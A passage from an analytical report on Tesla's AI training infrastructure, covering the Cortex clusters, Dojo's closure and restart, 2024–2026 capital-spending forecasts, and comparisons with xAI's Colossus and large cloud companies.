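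The safety statistic in the fourth-quarter update cannot replace such a test, because it provides very little evidence of what the new cluster contributed. Tesla reported one accident for every 5.94 million miles driven with its Autopilot technology, against a US average of one for every 0.70 million. But the figure covers Autopilot in general rather than V13, and drivers use Autopilot disproportionately on motorways, where there are fewer accidents per mile.

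Better evidence that the software had improved came in June 2025, when Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin with a safety rider in each car, and a Model Y drove itself for about 30 minutes from the factory to its buyer. Neither event shows how much of the progress came from Cortex. A larger cluster can also do only so much for cars already on the road, because the finished network still has to fit on the small chip inside them.

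### Dojo's closure and restart

In July 2024, as the Nvidia racks were arriving in Texas, Musk still presented Dojo as Tesla's way to avoid depending on Nvidia. According to Teslarati, he said that demand let Nvidia charge whatever the market would bear, and that "we've really got to make Dojo work". But his target for Dojo by the end of that year was the equivalent of 8,000 H100s, which would have been only about 9 percent of Tesla's total capacity. Tesla didn't mention Dojo in its fourth-quarter update.

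Tesla closed the Dojo project in August 2025. In its annual report, Tesla (2025) recorded $390 million in charges for supercomputer assets, cancelled contracts and employee terminations in the second half of 2025. It attributed them to the "convergence of AI chip design efforts". That passage doesn't name Dojo, but the timing and description fit. At Musk's 2024 price of $50,000 each, $390 million would have bought 7,800 H100s, close to the computing power he had wanted from Dojo.

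Dojo's closure had little effect on how Tesla trained its software in 2025, because nearly all of that training already ran on Nvidia chips. But it removed a possible alternative if Nvidia raised its prices or couldn't deliver. Tesla hadn't given up on its own training chips altogether. In the same quarter, it announced a deal for Samsung to manufacture chips in the United States for both inference and training. "Convergence" probably meant concentrating on one family of chips for both jobs, whereas Dojo had needed a separate design for training.

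In January 2026 Tesla restarted Dojo to develop a chip called Dojo 3. Converge Digest reported that the chip was still in development in the first quarter of 2026 and that Tesla hoped it would lower the cost of training. The chip gives Tesla some leverage in negotiations with Nvidia, but it can't reduce Tesla's dependence on Nvidia until it can train models, and Dojo's history of delays is a good reason to be cautious about when that will happen.

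### What Tesla planned to spend, and what it spent

Tesla forecast more than $10 billion in capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as factories and data centres, for 2024. The finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, repeated that forecast in July 2024 despite a dip in the second quarter, saying Tesla would spend more to bring the 50,000-GPU cluster online. Capex for the year was $11.34 billion. It peaked at $3.5 billion in the third quarter, when Tesla was filling the Texas building.

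In its annual report for 2024, Tesla (2024) expected capex to exceed $11 billion in 2025 and in each of the following two years. It later lowered the 2025 forecast to about $9 billion and spent slightly less than that, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Tesla, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The total was $8.53 billion, at least 22 percent less than the first forecast and 25 percent less than in 2024. The slower growth of Cortex in 2025 is consistent with that drop, but Tesla's accounts don't show how much of the drop was in spending on AI and how much was in spending on factories.

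Tesla has disclosed its AI capex only occasionally. It reported $1.0 billion for AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2024 and $0.6 billion in the second. On the January 2025 earnings call, Taneja put AI-related capex, including infrastructure, at about $5 billion. Data Center Dynamics reported this as the total Tesla had spent so far, while Tan (2025), in *Tesla completes 50k H100 GPU deployment in TX*, took it as a forecast for 2025 alone.

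The cumulative reading is much more likely. At $50,000 per H100, the 50,000 chips in Cortex would cost $2.5 billion, the 20,000 or so that Tesla added in early 2024 another $1 billion, and the 15,000 H100 equivalents it had before that perhaps $750 million. That totals $4.25 billion, leaving a reasonable amount for the building and its power supply. If the $5 billion were a forecast for one year, it would have been well over half of Tesla's capital spending in 2025. The 31,000 H100 equivalents Tesla added to Cortex in the first nine months of that year would have cost only about $1.6 billion at the same price.

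Even the $5 billion figure excludes running expenses such as electricity and engineers' pay. Tesla spreads the purchase price over several years as depreciation, and it reports data-centre depreciation under research and development expense. That expense rose by 41 percent in 2025, to $6.41 billion, and Tesla named AI as one of the main reasons. Cortex was therefore still adding to Tesla's reported costs in 2025, even though the company's capital spending fell that year.

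## Cortex 2 and the spending plans of 2026

Tesla's capital spending rose sharply in 2026. The company spent $13 billion in nine months, more than in any earlier full year. Some of it went on Cortex 2, a second training cluster at Giga Texas, which was training neural networks by April. At the end of September the two Cortex clusters together had more than 225 megawatts of computing, and Tesla was aiming for 400 megawatts of training capacity by the end of the year. It had also cut its 2026 spending forecast by a fifth.

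### Cortex 2 starts training

In April, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed Cortex 1 at more than 100,000 H100 equivalents and Cortex 2 at more than 130,000. Cortex 2 was in "early ramp", and according to a footnote, capacity at this stage includes expected capacity. Some of the 130,000 may not have been installed yet, so the two figures can't be added to find how much capacity Tesla had running.

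Three months later, Tesla had moved Cortex 2 to full "production" and switched to reporting capacity in megawatts. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives more than 90 megawatts for Cortex 1 and more than 115 for Cortex 2. Tesla also reported that its computing capacity in Texas, measured in megawatts, had more than doubled in the first half of the year. If the total was a little over 205 megawatts in June, it was at most about 100 the previous December. That is roughly the capacity of Cortex 1 alone, so nearly all of the growth came from Cortex 2.

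Growth was much slower in the third quarter. Tesla's October figures were more than 105 megawatts for Cortex 1 and more than 120 for Cortex 2, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report for Tencent's news site.

Neither of the first two updates names the chips in Cortex 2. Some vendors' blogs describe it as 100,000 H100s and H200s, but that is how Musk described the first Cortex in August 2024, so the blogs have probably confused the two clusters. Tesla also seems to count an H200 as about one H100, so 100,000 of these chips would come to about 100,000 H100 equivalents, well short of Tesla's figure of 130,000. Tesla filled Cortex 2 in 2026, so the cluster more likely contains Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have more than twice the 16-bit speed of an H100. In that case, 130,000 H100 equivalents would be 50,000 to 60,000 physical chips.

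### Megawatts instead of chips

Reporting a cluster's size in megawatts avoids one problem with H100 equivalents, which is having to choose which of a chip's speeds to compare. But newer chips do more arithmetic with the same amount of electricity, so Tesla could replace every H100 in Cortex 1 with a faster chip and report the same number of megawatts.

Tesla hasn't defined its "MW of compute" either. In Nvidia's servers, 100,000 H100s would use up to 128 megawatts, excluding cooling. Tesla's figures for Cortex 1 are lower, so they almost certainly leave out cooling. Tesla may also be counting typical power use instead of the maximum, or Cortex 1 may contain some newer, more efficient chips.

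Musk had forecast 500 megawatts of power and cooling for December 2025. In September 2026, the total was still only about 280 megawatts, estimated by adding a quarter for cooling and electrical losses to the 225 megawatts of computing.

The new target of 400 megawatts looks difficult too. Tesla added about 20 megawatts in Texas in the third quarter and would need about 175 in the fourth. Data centres do tend to add capacity in large blocks, and Cortex 2 grew from almost nothing to 115 megawatts in half a year. The target may also cover the whole company. Tesla's older clusters outside Texas had around 39,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, which might add 50 megawatts if they are still running. Tesla would still need to install 125 megawatts in three months, more than it installed in the first six months of the year.

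Tesla will therefore probably end 2026 below 400 megawatts, unless another large block was almost ready in October. Its figures from the first half of the year imply roughly 1,100 H100 equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the Texas clusters had about 250,000 H100 equivalents in September, and 400 megawatts would be about 450,000. Both chip estimates are rough because the ratio combines an April chip count that included expected capacity with a June power figure.

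### The spending forecast goes up and comes back down

In January 2026 Tesla told investors to expect more than $20 billion of capital expenditure for the year, well over double the 2025 total. On April 22 it raised this to about $25 billion, and finance chief Vaibhav Taneja warned that free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) would be negative for the rest of the year, according to The Next Web's *Tesla raises 2026 capex to $25 billion* (2026). Taneja repeated the $25 billion forecast in July, and Musk called 2026 a "massive capex year".

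Then, in its October quarterly filing, Tesla wrote that it expected capital spending "to be in excess of $20 billion in 2026". Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that the change was missing from the shareholder letter published the same day. "Quietly" is a little harsh, because Taneja also gave a figure of about $20 billion on that day's earnings call, according to the translated transcript in 财联社's *特斯拉财报会* (2026).

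Tesla's reported figures for the year so far are:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cortex 1 | Cortex 2 | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | >100,000 H100 equivalents | >130,000 H100 equivalents, including expected capacity | $2.49 billion | $1.44 billion |
| Second | >90 MW | >115 MW | $5.79 billion | −$1.09 billion |
| Third | >105 MW | >120 MW | $4.73 billion | $1.53 billion |

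Tesla spent $13.01 billion over the three quarters. Reaching the old forecast would take about $12 billion in the fourth quarter, more than double Tesla's quarterly record. Reaching the new one would take about $7 billion, which would also be a record, about 20 percent above the second quarter. Spending would therefore have to speed up again to meet even the lower forecast.

财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026) reported that Taneja attributed the reduction to efficient management of capital, but efficiency probably can't explain all of it. When Taneja repeated the $25 billion forecast in July, Tesla had spent $8.28 billion, which left nearly $17 billion for the second half of the year. Three months later, it needed $5 billion less, or about 30 percent of that remaining budget. Tesla is more likely to have moved some purchases into 2027 than to have saved that much so quickly. Taneja also expects capital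 spending to keep rising over the next few years, which fits a delay better than a permanent saving.

### Equipment Tesla hasn't paid for yet

Tesla's reported capital spending is a cash figure, so it includes equipment only once Tesla pays for it. If a supplier delivers racks to Texas in September and Tesla pays in November, the spending appears in the fourth quarter even though the racks arrived in the third.

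Lambert found that at the end of September Tesla had $3.67 billion of equipment and construction on its books that it had not paid for, up from $2.63 billion in June and $1.63 billion a year earlier. Tesla's cash spending this year already includes payments on last year's bills, so only the increase in unpaid bills should be added to it. Unpaid bills grew by $1.04 billion in the third quarter, which means Tesla added about $5.8 billion of equipment and construction, compared with the $4.73 billion it reported in cash spending. Over the 12 months to September, the same adjustment raises the total from $15.4 billion to about $17.4 billion.

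Late payment also made free cash flow look better. Analysts had expected Tesla to burn $4.99 billion in the third quarter, by 财联社's figures, but it generated $1.53 billion. About half of the difference came from capital spending, which was $3.2 billion below their estimate. If unpaid equipment bills had stayed at their June level, free cash flow would have been only about $0.5 billion. Changes in working capital, such as inventory, customer payments and ordinary suppliers' bills, added another $2.59 billion, which can easily reverse in a later quarter. Without either effect, Tesla would have burned about $2.1 billion.

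Tesla still has plenty of money, with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Taneja also announced a new credit line that Tesla doesn't plan to use this year. Chinese translations of the call differ on the size of the credit line, with 财联社 giving up to $3 billion and 苏 up to $30 billion. A $3 billion line would add little to Tesla's cash, but a $30 billion line would suggest that Tesla is preparing for much higher spending.

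### What the $20 billion buys

Tesla wrote in the October filing that its "SI initiatives", including computing infrastructure and data centres, were driving its 2026 spending. SI stands for "super intelligence", Tesla's new term for "artificial intelligence", according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026). The company also renamed its in-car chips, so AI5 became SI5. The new name doesn't indicate a new kind of project or a technical breakthrough.

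The total also covers new factory lines and what Tesla calls "company-operated SI-enabled assets", presumably mostly robotaxis. On the October call, Taneja said the main uses of capital over the next few years would be the robotaxi fleet, Optimus production, solar factories, AI computing and a semiconductor plant. That plant, Terafab, is a joint project with SpaceX in Austin. Musk hopes it will make its first test chips in mid-2027 and useful chips in volume in the third quarter of 2028.

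Tesla doesn't divide the total among these projects. GPUs, robotaxis and equipment for making robot hands all count as capital spending, so the forecast doesn't directly show how much Tesla is spending on training.

The cost of a similar data centre gives a rough estimate of Tesla's spending on computing in Texas. According to *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), the research group Epoch AI modelled the capital cost of Colossus, xAI's campus in Memphis, at $48.7 billion for 1.29 gigawatts of computing, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that price, the roughly 125 megawatts Tesla added in Texas in the first nine months of 2026 would cost about $4.7 billion, a little over a third of its capital spending. The true share could easily be a quarter or a half, since Tesla may pay different prices and may already have paid for equipment it hasn't switched on.

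The same price is another reason to doubt the 400-megawatt target. Adding 175 megawatts would cost about $6.6 billion, nearly all of the $7 billion Tesla needs to spend in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast. Tesla could still meet both the target and the forecast if it bought much of the hardware earlier, pays the bills in 2027, or spends well above $20 billion.

### The case for the spending, and investors' doubts

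Tesla's management presents the spending as the cost of entering markets much larger than the car market. In the second-quarter update, the company called this its "largest and most exciting period of investment" and warned that growth would be "non-linear". Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter, 67 percent more than a year earlier, which is some evidence of demand. It started using the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin on September 3, and management expects the robotaxi business to make a substantial profit in 2027.

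Optimus is the most direct argument for more training computers. Millions of customers' cars collect driving data for Tesla, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. Musk wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and let them practise in simulation and in the real world. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said on the October call that robots can't learn a task only by watching people and have to try it themselves. Simulating huge numbers of attempts and training on the results takes a lot of computing.

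Musk expects to solve the main problems with Optimus around the end of 2027 and only then deliver robots to other companies. By that time, the GPUs Tesla bought in 2026 will have lost much of their value. Buying early makes sense if the extra computing gets the product out sooner, but Tesla hasn't published evidence of how much time it saves.

Profits were already lower in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was flat at $28.05 billion, while net income fell 43 percent to $787 million and operating income fell 56 percent to $718 million. Research and development expense rose 69 percent, or about $1.1 billion, more than the $0.9 billion fall in operating income. Taneja attributed the growth in operating expenses to depreciation on AI computers, chip development and early production of new products, including Optimus. Training clusters account for only part of this growth, and Tesla doesn't report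 their depreciation separately.

Tesla's shares fell both after it raised capital spending and after it cut its spending forecast, though neither fall was a reaction to capital spending alone. S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026) reported a 13 percent drop in July, after Tesla disclosed a record $5.79 billion in capital spending for the quarter. Tesla had also missed profit estimates and posted negative free cash flow and an operating margin of 1.4 percent. In October it cut its spending forecast and reported positive free cash flow, and the shares fell 5 percent before the market opened the next day, according to The News International's *Tesla drops as spending cuts raise questions about AI and robotics plans* (2026). By then, investors were also thinking about a possible merger with SpaceX.

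Still, the two reactions can be consistent, since an investor could reasonably dislike the cost in July and worry about a delay in October. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, told reporters in October that lower spending is good news only if it doesn't sacrifice growth. He wanted to know whether Tesla had moved the investment to a different quarter or whether its robotaxi and Optimus projects were running well behind. The megawatt figures support the worry about delay, at least for computing, since Tesla added only about 20 megawatts in Texas in a quarter when it should have made much more progress toward 400.

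### Colossus and the cloud companies

Epoch AI, cited by Heffernan, estimates that Colossus, built by Musk's other AI business, had 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts of computing in September 2026, nearly six times the 225 megawatts in Tesla's two Cortex clusters that month. Epoch's figure excludes cooling, and Tesla's seems to as well, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Even if Tesla reached 400 megawatts, Colossus would be more than three times as large.

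The gap may widen. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that SpaceX's AI division was heading for 1.44 million GPUs in operation and building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them. On November 29 Musk wrote that a new grid connection would give Colossus 2, the newer part of the campus, almost another gigawatt. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the electricity, has not confirmed the amount or a date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

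Part of the difference comes from what the companies need. SpaceX runs its chatbot, Grok, in data centres and has tenants at Colossus, while Tesla's finished networks run mostly on chips in its cars. The 12,000 H100s that Musk redirected in the 2023 chip swap explain almost none of the present gap. They would use about 15 megawatts, roughly 1 percent of the power Colossus now has, though they mattered at the time because Tesla had so few.

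Tesla also spends much less than the largest technology companies. Early in 2026, Tesla forecast a little over $20 billion of capital expenditure for the year, while Amazon forecast about $200 billion, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Tesla's includes car factories. Amazon and Alphabet also rent much of their computing to other companies, so Meta, which builds mainly for its own products, is a closer comparison. Its forecast was about six times Tesla's.
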